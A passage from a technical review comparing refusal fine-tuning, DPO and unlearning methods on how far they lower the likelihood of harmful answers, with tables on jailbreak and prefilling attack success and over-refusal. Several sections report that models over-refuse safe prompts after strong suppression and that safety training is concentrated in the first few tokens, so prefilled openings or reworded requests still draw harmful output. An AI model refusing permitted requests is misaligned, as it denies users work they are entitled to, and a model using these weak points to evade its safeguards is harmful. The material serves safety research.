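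The tail is harder to measure well. With 100 prompts, the worst 5% is five prompts, and the result depends on the researcher's choice of threshold. Prompts where the harmful answer was already very unlikely may also show no change without being dangerous, so measuring the tail requires absolute likelihoods as well as changes.

### What to report

A figure for how far harmful responses fell is much easier to interpret if it comes with:

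- the two checkpoints compared, with the prompt format and numerical precision used for each;
- β, and the changes in the chosen and rejected responses separately, in nats;
- who wrote the harmful texts, how the researcher selected them, and whether the model trained on them;
- their lengths and starting log-probabilities;
- the change in the first few tokens as well as in the whole response;
- the change in harmless texts of similar length from the same source;
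- the spread across prompts, including the share on which nothing fell;
- the harmful rate in free generation before and after training, with the number of prompts and samples, the temperature and the number of training seeds;
- the refusal rate on harmless requests.

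## Refusal fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning compared on the same harmful responses

The runs so far used different models and different harmful texts, so their figures can't show which kind of training lowers the likelihood of harmful responses most. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct comparison available. It scored the same harmful answers after refusal fine-tuning, DPO and three unlearning methods, and also measured how often each model answered harmful requests and refused safe ones.

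### The experiment

The researchers split 200 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, into 100 for training and 100 for testing. For each training request, GPT-4o wrote a refusal and an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B wrote a harmful answer. People checked both. The pairs are therefore clear-cut and off-policy, meaning that the model being trained didn't write them.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on this data for four epochs, mixed with 1,000 harmless dialogues. The methods use the harmful answers in different ways:

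- Refusal fine-tuning ignores them and only raises the probability of the refusals.
- DPO compares them with the refusals. One run used a large β and another a small β.
- Safe Unlearning adds negative preference optimization (NPO), the unlearning loss that Zhao and colleagues also used in DOOR, to refusal fine-tuning.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's hidden states on harmful answers towards a random vector.
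- Circuit Breaker pushes those hidden states to be at right angles to the original ones.

The RMU and Circuit Breaker losses don't include the probability of harmful text, so any fall in that probability is a side effect.

The uncensored Llama also generated harmful answers to the 100 test requests, and the researchers computed each trained model's perplexity on these answers. Neither the requests nor the answers were in the models' training data.

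The baseline is a copy of each model fine-tuned only on the harmless dialogues. Every method also used these dialogues, so comparing it with the baseline isolates the effect of the safety data. But harmless fine-tuning alone can weaken refusals. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on medical instructions alone, and all four then gave harmful answers to plain requests more often. In Llama-3.2-3B, the harmful rate on one set of requests rose from 2% to 9%. Part of the improvement over the baseline may therefore just restore safety that the released models already had.

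### Small falls are enough for plain requests

The table below gives the Llama results. The perplexities, harmful rates and attack results are for the 100 unseen requests. The fall is the difference between the logarithms of the two perplexities, in nats per token. "Worst attack" is the highest harmful rate across five kinds of adversarial test, and the last column covers 250 safe prompts that look dangerous.

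| Training | Perplexity | Fall per token | Harmful rate, plain requests | Worst attack | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.71 | – | 25% | 91% | 4.0% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 1.74 | 0.02 | 17% | 88% | 4.4% |
| DPO, large β | 2.2 | 0.25 | 0% | 48% | 8.8% |
| DPO, small β | 855,000 | 13.1 | 0% | 14% | 35.6% |
| RMU | 33,700 | 9.9 | 0% | 11% | 11.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 1,760,000 | 13.8 | 0% | 7% | 5.2% |
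| Safe Unlearning | 589,000 | 12.7 | 0% | 15% | 29.6% |

DPO with a large β lowered the typical probability of a harmful token only from about 0.58 to 0.45, yet compliance with plain harmful requests fell to 0%. DPO with a small β made the same tokens about 500,000 times less likely than they were under the baseline, but compliance could not fall any further. A small average drop in probability can be enough because it may include a large drop for the opening tokens, which determine whether the model complies or refuses.

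The zeros are less exact than they look, because each comes from only 100 requests and greedy decoding.

Refusal fine-tuning may have done poorly here because the training was too light. After four epochs, Llama still gave harmful answers to 16% of the requests in its training set, and Mistral to 25%. A failure to generalize can't explain those answers. Refusal fine-tuning worked much better on Manacá, whose developers used about 15 times as many refusals, although the model and benchmark were different.

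The harmful rate can also fall without any rise in perplexity on harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on larger Qwen2.5 models. Refusal fine-tuning left the 32-billion-parameter model's perplexity on unseen harmful answers at 1.94, yet its harmful rate under a set of handwritten attack prompts fell from 42.7% to 22.9%. In the 14-billion-parameter model, harmful answers became slightly more likely (perplexity fell from 1.94 to 1.93), but the harmful rate still fell by almost half. Halving the harmful rate by reweighting lowers the log-likelihood of a whole harmful response by only 0.7 nats, which barely changes the per-token average.

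Very large falls in the likelihood of harmful answers seem to help against attacks. On Llama, every method that raised the perplexity of those answers into the tens of thousands or beyond kept the harmful rate under the worst attack at 15% or below, against 48% for large-β DPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a defence against attacks needs to make harmful answers sufficiently unlikely. Among the methods with very large falls, though, a larger fall did not reliably bring a lower harmful rate. RMU had the smallest fall of the four on Llama but the second-lowest harmful rate under the worst attack. On the Qwen models, Safe Unlearning lowered the log-likelihood of harmful answers by 19 to 33 nats per token, depending on the model, yet the harmful rate under the handwritten prompts was between 0.2% and 0.6% for all of them.

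### Mistral, and the missing β values

The same comparison on Mistral gives a broadly similar picture:

| Training | Perplexity | Fall per token | Harmful rate, plain requests | Worst attack | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.84 | – | 67% | 94% | 2.8% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 1.96 | 0.06 | 34% | 85% | 5.6% |
| DPO, large β | 39.9 | 3.1 | 0% | 41% | 17.6% |
| DPO, small β | 16,700,000 | 16.0 | 0% | 25% | 24.4% |
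| RMU | 4,580 | 7.8 | 2% | 52% | 2.0% |
| Circuit Breaker | 21,500 | 9.4 | 0% | 19% | 10.0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 763,000 | 12.9 | 1% | 26% | 7.2% |

Mistral started out much less safe than Llama, and large-β DPO lowered the log-likelihood of its harmful answers by 3.1 nats per token, about twelve times as much as in Llama. RMU lowered the likelihood much more than large-β DPO but did worse in the worst attack, which is another reason not to infer safety from perplexity.

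Zhang and colleagues describe the two β values only as large and small, which rules out a direct comparison with other runs at β = 0.1. Small-β DPO lowered Llama's log-likelihood on the training answers by 13.5 nats per token, or about 2,700 nats for a hypothetical answer of 200 tokens. At β = 0.1 that would be a margin of 270, and the DPO gradient practically vanishes at much smaller margins. This suggests that either β was far below 0.1 or a few updates overshot.

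### Harmful tokens rated below chance

A model that had forgotten everything would give each token in its vocabulary the same probability. Its perplexity on any text would equal the size of the vocabulary, which is about 128,000 for Llama-3.1. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a text of T tokens would have a log-probability of −T ln V, or −11.8 nats per token for Llama. Sasaki and colleagues train towards this state for everything outside the subjects they want a model to keep.

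On Llama, small-β DPO lowered the average log-likelihood of the unseen harmful answers to −13.7 nats per token. A typical token in them was about seven times less likely than if the model had picked uniformly at random from its vocabulary, which would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size. Circuit Breaker and Safe Unlearning also raised Llama's perplexity above that level. On Mistral, whose vocabulary has about 33,000 tokens, small-β DPO and Safe Unlearning raised perplexity above the vocabulary size.

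Reweighting alone can't produce perplexities this high, so training must have suppressed the later tokens too. Suppose that training cut the chance of starting a harmful answer from 25% to one in a trillion and left the continuation unchanged. Every harmful answer would lose 26 nats of log-likelihood, which is 0.13 nats per token for a 200-token answer, and the perplexity would rise only from 1.71 to 1.95. To reach 855,000 by reweighting alone, the chance of starting a harmful answer would have to fall to around 1 in 10¹¹⁴⁰, which would require differences between token scores in the thousands.

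By the same arithmetic, RMU's perplexity of 33,700 is also far higher than reweighting could produce, even though it is below Llama's vocabulary size. The perplexity of 2.2 under large-β DPO is ambiguous because it amounts to 50 nats over 200 tokens, and a few opening tokens could account for much of that.

Single-token probabilities support this reading. Zhang and colleagues also applied Safe Unlearning to Vicuna-7B, an older chat model, and measured word probabilities in a harmful answer to an unseen request. The original model gave a probability of 0.998 to one word that repeated a word from the request. After unlearning, the probability was 0.00004, even with the same preceding words. *SafeLLM* (2025), which describes another unlearning method, reports a similar drop, from 0.350 to 6 × 10⁻⁹ on questions about counterfeiting, and high perplexity on harmful test answers.

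Prefilling attacks supply a harmful opening for the model to continue. On unseen requests, the Llama baseline continued harmfully 87% of the time and the model with refusal fine-tuning 88%, so refusal fine-tuning made almost no difference. The rate was 12% after large-β DPO, and 0% after small-β DPO and after each of the three unlearning methods.

The below-chance figures rely on a conversion to nats that assumes each perplexity comes from one average over all tokens. If the researchers averaged the perplexities of individual answers instead, a few extreme answers could dominate the result, and the likelihood of the typical answer would have fallen by less.

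A model with a below-chance rating may still have the knowledge, because the rating shows only that the model puts its probability on other tokens. Those tokens could form a refusal, as intended, or junk. In the Vicuna runs, DPO sometimes lowered the probability of refusals along with that of harmful answers, as also happens in ordinary DPO runs, and the model could then give repetitive, broken replies to complicated attack prompts. Plain gradient ascent, which lowers the log-probability of harmful answers with nothing to slow the decline, was worse. Even with a cutoff at −15, the log-probability could drop to nearly −60. The harmful rate counts garbled replies as harmless, so it can't distinguish them from clean refusals.

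*JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues) found that successful attacks on unlearned models mainly activate parameters in the middle layers that unlearning had left intact, which is another reason to doubt that the knowledge is gone.

### Why unseen answers fall almost as far

Training on 100 requests lowered the likelihood of answers to 100 different requests, and usually by nearly as much. The falls are again in nats per token:

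| Training | Llama, trained answers | Llama, unseen answers | Mistral, trained answers | Mistral, unseen answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, large β | 0.41 | 0.25 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| DPO, small β | 13.5 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| RMU | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| Circuit Breaker | 13.9 | 13.8 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Safe Unlearning | 13.8 | 12.7 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

With a small β, the likelihood of the unseen answers fell 97% as much as that of the trained ones in Llama and 99% as much in Mistral. With a large β, the figures were about 62% and 82%. Zhang and colleagues call this spread to unseen answers a ripple effect and attribute it to what harmful answers have in common.

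The models' hidden states explain part of this. When the researchers plotted them for many responses, the harmful responses formed one cluster and the harmless ones another, even with the question removed. Training that makes a few harmful responses less likely would then make the others less likely too. An attack prompt shifts the hidden state of a harmful question a long way, so a model that has learned to recognize harmful questions may miss the disguised version. The hidden state of the harmful answer changes much less, so the researchers expect training on answers to hold up better than training on questions.

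Answers to different harmful requests also share content, such as advice on avoiding recognition, which can appear in answers about several property crimes. The answers share openings too, such as "Here are a few". After Safe Unlearning, Vicuna's probability for "Here" at the start of such a phrase fell from 0.42 to 10⁻¹¹ in the answer to an unseen request about damaging someone's property, but only from 0.950 to 0.934 in an answer about Christmas traditions. The model had learned to avoid the phrase only where it would introduce something harmful.

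This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out simpler ones. The same uncensored Llama wrote the harmful answers for training and for testing, so the trained models could have learned to avoid its style after dangerous requests. Training may also have made refusals so likely after these requests that any other response became unlikely, whether harmful or not. Scoring a harmless text by the same Llama after the same harmful requests would help distinguish these explanations. The stable "Here" in the Christmas answer doesn't settle the question, because that answer followed a harmless question.

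The trained models also stopped writing harmful answers of their own, so the change in behaviour can't come only from one writer's style. The change also carries over to other datasets. Sasaki and colleagues trained four models with DPO on 40,000 safety pairs from one dataset, alongside medical instructions, and tested them on plain harmful requests from two other datasets. The models complied with at most 2.8% of the requests, compared with 6% to 19% after training on the medical instructions alone.

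Unlearning didn't always beat DPO in that study. Gradient ascent on 40,000 harmful answers reduced compliance with plain requests to 0% in all four models. Under attack, the unlearned models still gave harmful answers 21% to 42% of the time, and DPO did better on every model, though only slightly on one. Safe Unlearning may also be hard to reproduce. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that NPO, the loss Safe Unlearning builds on, was dropped as a baseline because it didn't work well on the paper's benchmarks even after much tuning. That version of NPO used no safe examples, whereas Safe Unlearning includes refusals and harmless dialogues, so the extra terms may account for much of its effect.

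### Harms that the training misses

The ripple effect is weakest for open-ended requests. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the attacks that still succeeded involved requests for persuasive writing, such as a post that demeans a group of people. Suppressing one set of instructions for a dangerous task also affects other instructions for that task because they contain much the same steps, whereas two hateful essays on the same subject can use entirely different arguments. The most successful attack against Safe Unlearning got harmful answers from Llama on 15% of unseen requests and from Mistral on 26%.

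Another gap is harm that the request doesn't state openly. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang et al., 2026) applied DPO to models that handle both images and text, then tested them on requests that sound innocent but would be dangerous in the pictured situation, and on openly malicious versions of the same requests. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO cut the share of hazards that the model missed completely by 38.9 percentage points for the malicious versions but only 14.1 for the innocent-sounding ones. The stronger Qwen3-VL-4B got worse on the innocent-sounding requests, missing 78.7% of hazards after DPO on one dataset, up from 67.5%. Punctuation made up 56.1% of the tokens whose probabilities DPO shifted most in that model, so the training seems to have changed the format of its answers more than how well it recognized the danger. These results measure whether a model notices a hazard, not the probability of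 a given harmful text, but they make it unlikely that a reduction measured on HarmBench extends to every kind of harm.

Unlearning can also remove knowledge the developer wants to keep. *RippleBench*, by Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues, presents a tool for measuring such side effects and gives the example of a model that loses some knowledge of allergies when its developer removes virology. Zhang and colleagues made a first check by asking 100 harmless questions, such as what a VPN is, that drew on the same facts as the unlearned answers. After unlearning, Vicuna still answered 98% of them helpfully and Mistral 97%.

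### The cost in over-refusal

The larger side effect was that the models refused more safe requests. Of the 250 safe prompts, the Llama baseline refused 10, the large-β DPO model refused 22 and the small-β DPO model refused 89. General ability scores hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the problem.

The smaller β helped only under attack. The harmful rate on plain harmful requests was already 0%, and the smaller β quadrupled the number of safe prompts refused. Whether the added protection justifies the extra refusals depends on who uses the model, but a developer who mainly wants plain harmful requests refused has little reason to lower the log-likelihood of harmful answers by 13 nats per token.

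Strongly suppressing harmful text doesn't have to cause over-refusal. Circuit Breaker lowered the likelihood of unseen harmful answers on Llama slightly more than small-β DPO did, yet the Circuit Breaker model refused only 13 safe prompts. This may be because Circuit Breaker's loss, as Zhang and colleagues write it, has no term that rewards refusing, whereas DPO and Safe Unlearning train on refusals while strongly penalizing harmful answers. The Mistral results only partly fit this explanation, because the Safe Unlearning model refused 7.2% of safe prompts and the Circuit Breaker model refused 10.0%.

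Refusal fine-tuning had the lowest over-refusal of any safety method on Llama, probably because it had changed the model so little. *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) describes what can happen when it runs for longer, in this case to stop a speech model from revealing private information. After 25 epochs of refusal fine-tuning, the model leaked 1.5% of that information, but its accuracy on non-private questions had fallen to 36.1% because it refused those as well. After 20 epochs of DPO, the model leaked 9.8% and its accuracy was 57.5%. At similar levels of leakage, gradient ascent kept the most accuracy and refusal fine-tuning the least. But the model trained by gradient ascent made up answers to private questions instead of declining them, and a user could easily mistake those answers for real information.

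Zhang and colleagues point out that developers can also reduce over-refusal substantially by training on safe prompts that look dangerous, as the original work on Circuit Breaker showed.

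## Whether rewordings of a suppressed response become less likely too

In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, training on one set of harmful answers also lowered the likelihood of answers to other requests. Rewordings of a trained answer resemble it more than answers to other requests do, so their likelihood should fall too, and in ordinary DPO runs it does. But in some unlearning experiments, the model stopped producing a particular sentence and gave the same information in different words.

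### How rewordings move during SFT and DPO

Ren and Sutherland tracked rewordings in the same runs that revealed the squeezing effect. They picked 500 of their 5,000 training examples and scored 14 responses to each prompt at regular intervals:

- the model's own answer from before training;
- the chosen response and three variants of it;
- the rejected response and three variants of it;
- the chosen responses to two other prompts, one from the training set and one from the test set;
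- a random English sentence;
- two ungrammatical strings, made by shuffling the words of the chosen response and of a random sentence.

The model wrote one variant of each response itself, using the original as a guide. ChatGPT wrote the other two, one with instructions to keep the meaning and change the words, and the other with instructions to keep the format and change the meaning as much as possible. The last variant shouldn't count as a rewording, but ChatGPT didn't always change the meaning as instructed. In the printed example, the rejected response offers more help if the user explains the situation, and both of ChatGPT's versions do too.

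During SFT on the chosen responses, their average log-probability rose from about −130 to −90 nats. The log-probability of the rewordings rose slightly at first and then fell, as did that of the rejected responses and the random sentences. That of the ungrammatical strings fell from the start. Rewordings of the chosen response fell more slowly than the model's original answer, while rewordings of the rejected response fell about as fast as that answer. When the researchers trained on the rejected responses instead, the pattern reversed. Raising the likelihood of a text therefore also raises the likelihood of its rewordings, but in these runs the effect was too weak to keep them rising.

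During DPO, when nearly everything lost probability, the rejected response fell fastest, followed by its rewordings, then rewordings of the chosen response, and finally the chosen response. The order was similar across the Pythia and Qwen models and on both datasets. Ren and Sutherland show the declines only as curves, but judging by the axes, the reworded rejected responses lost tens of nats of log-probability.

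Random sentences and shuffled words also became less likely, so much of that fall is not specific to rewordings. The difference between the two sets of rewordings is better evidence. ChatGPT wrote both sets for the same prompts and with the same instructions, so a general drift away from ChatGPT's style should affect them about equally. The likelihood of the rewordings of rejected responses still fell faster, which suggests that training against a rejected response also makes other versions of it somewhat less likely.

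The model's measure of similarity may differ from a reader's. In a separate SFT test, training on one ChatGPT text strongly affected the others, however different their meanings were. Suppressing a harmful answer might therefore have less effect on the likelihood of rewordings in a very different style.

Ren and Sutherland also built a second set of probes from prompts the model had never trained on, but they report it only for SFT, so how much DPO lowers the likelihood of reworded rejected answers to new prompts remains unknown. Under SFT, the likelihood curves of the chosen responses changed the most with the new prompts, and those of the rewordings changed less.

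### A suppressed sentence and a fact that survived

The clearest contrary case comes from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tried to make Llama 3.2 1B forget 10% of TOFU, an unlearning benchmark of questions and answers about fictional authors. GPT-4 invented the authors' birthplaces, genres and awards, so a model can learn these details only by fine-tuning on the dataset. They used negative preference optimization (NPO), the unlearning loss that also appears in DOOR and Safe Unlearning. Apart from a constant factor, NPO is the DPO loss without the chosen response. Its push on the answer's log-probability starts at 1 and weakens as the answer becomes less likely. At β = 0.1, the push is 0.54 after a fall of 10 nats and 0.013 after a fall of 50. Plain gradient ascent keeps the push at 1, and in the same experiment it broke the model, which answered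 by repeating the word "always".

One question was which language an author named Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in. The original answer was that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO cut the model's score for this answer from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still replied, "She mainly writes in English."

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) explains that the score is a geometric mean of token probabilities. The sentence's log-probability therefore fell by an average of 2.8 nats per token. If the sentence has 20 tokens, the whole sentence's probability fell from about 0.67 to 4 × 10⁻²⁵, but the model still produced the fact on the first try.

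A single example proves little, especially since a model could guess "English". Several other examples are weak for a similar reason. One question says that the author was born in Baghdad and asks how the city influenced his work, so a model could answer about Baghdad without remembering anything about him. A question about another author's novel is more convincing. A larger model still gave the correct invented title, *The Village That Vanished*, after the score of the original sentence had dropped to 0.17.

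Li and colleagues also checked whether this happens systematically. They generated many answers from the original model and sorted them into the most likely 20%, the next 40% and the rest. An AI judge rated the most likely group as closest in meaning to the original answers. After NPO, the model's answers were almost as close as that group, and much closer than those of a model retrained without the forgotten data. The retrained model is a baseline for how close guessing alone would get.

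They then tracked each group's log-probability during training. Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the most likely group gained probability as the target sentence lost it. The gain lasted under NPO, but gradient ascent later lowered that group's probability too, as the model broke down.

*ReLearn* (2025) describes a similar "probability seesaw" for single tokens. In a Llama 2 model that gave several tokens substantial probability, NPO made the second most likely token the most likely, and that token could also reveal the sensitive information. In a Gemma model where one token had nearly all the probability, suppressing it spread the probability over more or less random tokens.

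### When a fall spreads and when it flows to a neighbour

Training that lowers a response's likelihood also tends to lower the likelihood of its rewordings, though by less, because the same parameters determine both. But the probability removed from the response shifts to outputs that were already likely, an effect called squeezing, and this can raise the likelihood of rewordings because they are often among those outputs.

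Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, and training lowers the score of the target sentence by 3 before the softmax. The table shows the resulting probabilities when different shares of that push also reach the rewording:

| Share of the push reaching the rewording | Target sentence | Rewording | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0% | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
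| 50% | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.67 |

The rewording loses probability only if more than about 56% of the push reaches it. With no sharing, its probability more than doubles.

Suppressing a long harmful answer frees almost no probability at the level of the whole text, because any one long text is very unlikely, but suppressing its individual tokens can free much more. If a word has a probability of 0.5 in its context, suppressing it frees a lot of probability for synonyms. Which words become more likely depends on the position. At the start of a reply, a model that often refuses will probably shift towards a refusal. Halfway through a set of instructions, the most likely alternative is usually another way of giving the same instruction.

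Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends the work with Sutherland. It lists three things that determine how much lowering the likelihood of one response affects another: how severe the squeezing is on the trained text, how similar the two texts are to the model, and how likely the other response already is.

The thesis also examines why DPO's upward push on the chosen response doesn't cancel the squeezing, a question the earlier paper left open. In a small experiment, Ren trained a model with a 16-token vocabulary on random sequences, raising the likelihood of some and lowering that of others. With upward pushes alone, the model's predictions became flatter, because different sequences raised different tokens. Adding downward pushes of equal strength made the predictions more peaked, because each one boosted whichever token was already most likely and their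 effects added up. Because the experiment used a fixed random vector for each context, it left out the sharing between similar texts and can't show which effect is stronger in a real language model.

How a model learned a fact also seems to affect how well it can be unlearned. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on one description of each fact with models fine-tuned on several paraphrases. Across four combinations of dataset and model, unlearning worked better on the models that had seen paraphrases. This is plausibly because learning a fact in several wordings leads the model to store it in a more shared form, so suppressing one wording also suppresses the others. If so, harmful knowledge that appears in many wordings in the pre-training data should be easier to suppress across rewordings than a TOFU answer, which the model may have seen in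 only one.

### Penalizing the model's own confident answers

Li and colleagues' remedy is to lower the likelihood of the alternatives along with the target. They do this in two ways:

1. **BS-T** works on single tokens. At each position, it divides the penalty between the target token and the model's k most likely tokens, in proportion to their current probabilities. A setting λ fixes the share that goes to the second group.
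2. **BS-S** works on whole answers. It samples up to five confident answers from the model for each prompt and adds them to the texts to be forgotten.

In their plots, both versions steadily lowered the likelihood of the target and of the group of answers that had gained under NPO. The table gives a combined score for forgetting and retained ability when the models had to forget 10% of TOFU:

| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
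|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| BS-T | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| BS-S | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Retrained without the data | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The gains over NPO are small and come mostly from retained ability. On forgetting alone, NPO already matched the retrained models, even though that score includes the likelihood of paraphrased answers. BS-S had a larger advantage with 5% of the data, raising the 8B model's combined score from 0.53 to 0.60.

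It is less clear whether BS-T and BS-S stop the model from rewording suppressed responses. An AI judge gave both better marks than NPO, but the judge's printed instructions conflict, since they define a higher mark as better and the top mark as identical meaning. In the example about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the BS-T model gave the fluent but false answer that she writes in a Taiwanese dialect, and the BS-S model's answer was partly garbled. When asked about another author's translations, both models still answered that her books were available in many languages.

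BS-T may also do less than its description suggests. Suppose the target token has a probability of 0.6 and two alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1. A step of gradient ascent lowers the target's score by 0.4 and raises the alternatives' scores by 0.3 and 0.1. With λ = 0.5 and all three tokens among the top k, BS-T takes the same step at half the size (−0.2, +0.15 and +0.05), so the alternatives still gain. This holds whenever the top k tokens have nearly all the probability, unless the researcher smooths the model's predictions first. Part of BS-T's benefit could then come from making the suppression weaker relative to the training that preserves other abilities.

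BS-S has a related limitation. Pushing down random samples of a model's current answers has no effect on average, because each answer is pushed down in proportion to how often the model gives it, and rescaling the probabilities cancels this out. The method needs samples that are more concentrated than the model's normal output, so Li and colleagues try to get them by choosing confident answers. For safety training, a more direct version would penalize only the samples that a judge labels harmful, which is close to what RLHF already does.

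### What this implies for harmful answers

TOFU's facts are made-up biographical details. To apply the result to harmful answers, we have to assume that a model handles instructions for a crime much as it handles these details, and there are several reasons to doubt this.

The TOFU models had memorized their answers almost word for word, so suppressing one sentence freed much more probability than suppressing a single long harmful answer would. NPO also doesn't train the model on a replacement answer, whereas DPO on safety pairs and Safe Unlearning both train it on refusals, which can take up the freed probability. Harmful answers also form their own cluster in the model's hidden states, while the author facts to be forgotten closely resemble the ones to be kept.

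All three differences suggest that rewordings of harmful answers should fall further in likelihood than rewordings of TOFU answers. But a set of instructions can be reworded in far more ways than a one-word fact. The TOFU result is probably most relevant to developers who lower the likelihood of harmful texts without also training refusals.

Li and colleagues tested NPO and BS-S on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge where guessing would give 25% accuracy. NPO cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64% to 27% on biology questions and from 45% to 30% on cybersecurity questions. BS-S cut it to 26% and 27%. NPO's effect therefore extended beyond one wording, but multiple-choice results don't show what the model would write in answer to an open-ended question.

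No published experiment seems to have measured the likelihood of reworded harmful answers before and after preference training or unlearning. Ren and Sutherland's data included Anthropic's helpful-harmless pairs, some of which involve harmful requests, but they didn't report results for those requests separately.

The nearest evidence concerns rewordings of the *request*. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rephrase harmful requests and then sampled 100 answers to each version. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer:

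| Model | Original request | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

Picking the worst of several rewordings gives each request more chances to draw a harmful answer, so some increase was inevitable. The comparison also lacks a measurement from before safety training, when the rewordings might have drawn even more harmful answers. It does show that a low rate of harmful answers on one phrasing of a request can be a poor predictor of the rate on others.

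A direct test could take the rejected responses from a safety dataset, have a different writer reword them, and measure the likelihood of the rewordings and of harmless texts by the same writer, before and after training. Even if the rewordings became less likely, that wouldn't establish that the model had lost the information. Lee and colleagues tested how well various scores distinguish 30 models trained on a set of TOFU facts from 30 not trained on them. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the likelihood of the original answers scored 0.82 and the likelihood of paraphrased answers only 0.71.

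Their own method did better, at 0.97. It copies hidden states from the unlearned model into the original one, layer by layer, and measures how much less likely the fact becomes. Unlearning counts as complete if the likelihood falls as much as it does with hidden states from a model that never saw the fact. The method would be hard to apply to harmful answers, because it needs a comparison model that never learned the harmful material, which developers rarely have.

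## Where in a harmful response the probability falls

The log-probability of a harmful response can fall by 15 nats gradually over hundreds of tokens or entirely within the first three, with very different effects on users. In the released chat models that researchers have measured, the probabilities of the first few tokens changed most. DPO on harmful answers can also change the probabilities of much later tokens.

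### Divergence from the base model, token by token

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate a harmful answer to each of the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. At every position in these answers, they computed the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of each chat model and its base model, given the same preceding text.

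For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. They show the result only as curves. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports values for Llama-3.1-8B on requests from the same benchmark of about 1.8 nats per token at the start of the response and about 0.5 further on.

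The change per token is largest at the start, but most of the total change could still come from later tokens. Five tokens at 1.8 nats each add up to 9 nats, while another 195 tokens at 0.5 nats each would add up to about 98.

KL divergence can also understate the fall in the harmful text's likelihood, because tokens that the chat model has almost stopped producing hardly count towards it. If the chat model removes a token that had a 39% chance under the base model and raises the other tokens in proportion, the divergence is only about 0.5 nats. Low divergence late in an answer therefore doesn't prove that the harmful tokens there kept their probability.

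The divergence between a chat model and its base model reflects changes in tone and formatting as well as safety training. The model in *ShallowDefend* writes an assessment of the request before deciding whether to help. It diverges sharply from its base model at the first token and stays different throughout. An unaligned model in the same framework diverges in the same way, so the divergence between the aligned and unaligned models is a better measure of the safety training.

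### A refusal opening is nearly enough

In ordinary text, a reply that starts with "I cannot" rarely goes on to help, so a base model should already know how to finish a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the first words of a refusal and letting the base models write the rest. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the result harmful:

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
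|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With the longest supplied opening, the base models were about as safe as the chat models were with none. The chat models' harmful rates were 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma).

The chat models usually start with a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to the benchmark, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Training that only made these words likely would produce most of the safety that users see, but these figures don't show that the developers' training did only that.

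A more direct test is to start a harmful answer and let the model continue it. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42% of the time when given the first five tokens and 57% when given the first 40. Its base model answered harmfully 69% of the time without such an opening, so the chat model is probably still less likely than the base model to produce harmful text at later positions.

### Fifteen nats in three tokens

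A harmful answer of 200 tokens with a perplexity of 3 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁹⁶. If training lowers the log-probability of each of its first three tokens by 5 nats and leaves the other 197 unchanged, the answer's log-probability falls by 15 nats. This makes the answer about 3.3 million times less likely, with a probability of about 1 × 10⁻¹⁰².

The log-probability falls by an average of only 15/200 = 0.075 nats per token, so perplexity rises by a factor of exp(0.075), or about 1.08, from 3.00 to 3.23.

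Now suppose that the model used to comply with this request 90% of the time, and that every compliant answer began with three tokens that have now lost 15 nats between them. The table compares this with a model in which the same 15 nats came evenly from all 200 tokens:

| | First three tokens only | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 3.00 to 3.23 | 3.00 to 3.23 |
| Fall in the first three tokens | 15 nats | 0.225 nats |
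| Fall in the other 197 tokens | 0 nats | 14.8 nats |
| Chance of starting to comply | 90% to 1 in 3.6 million | 90% to 72% |

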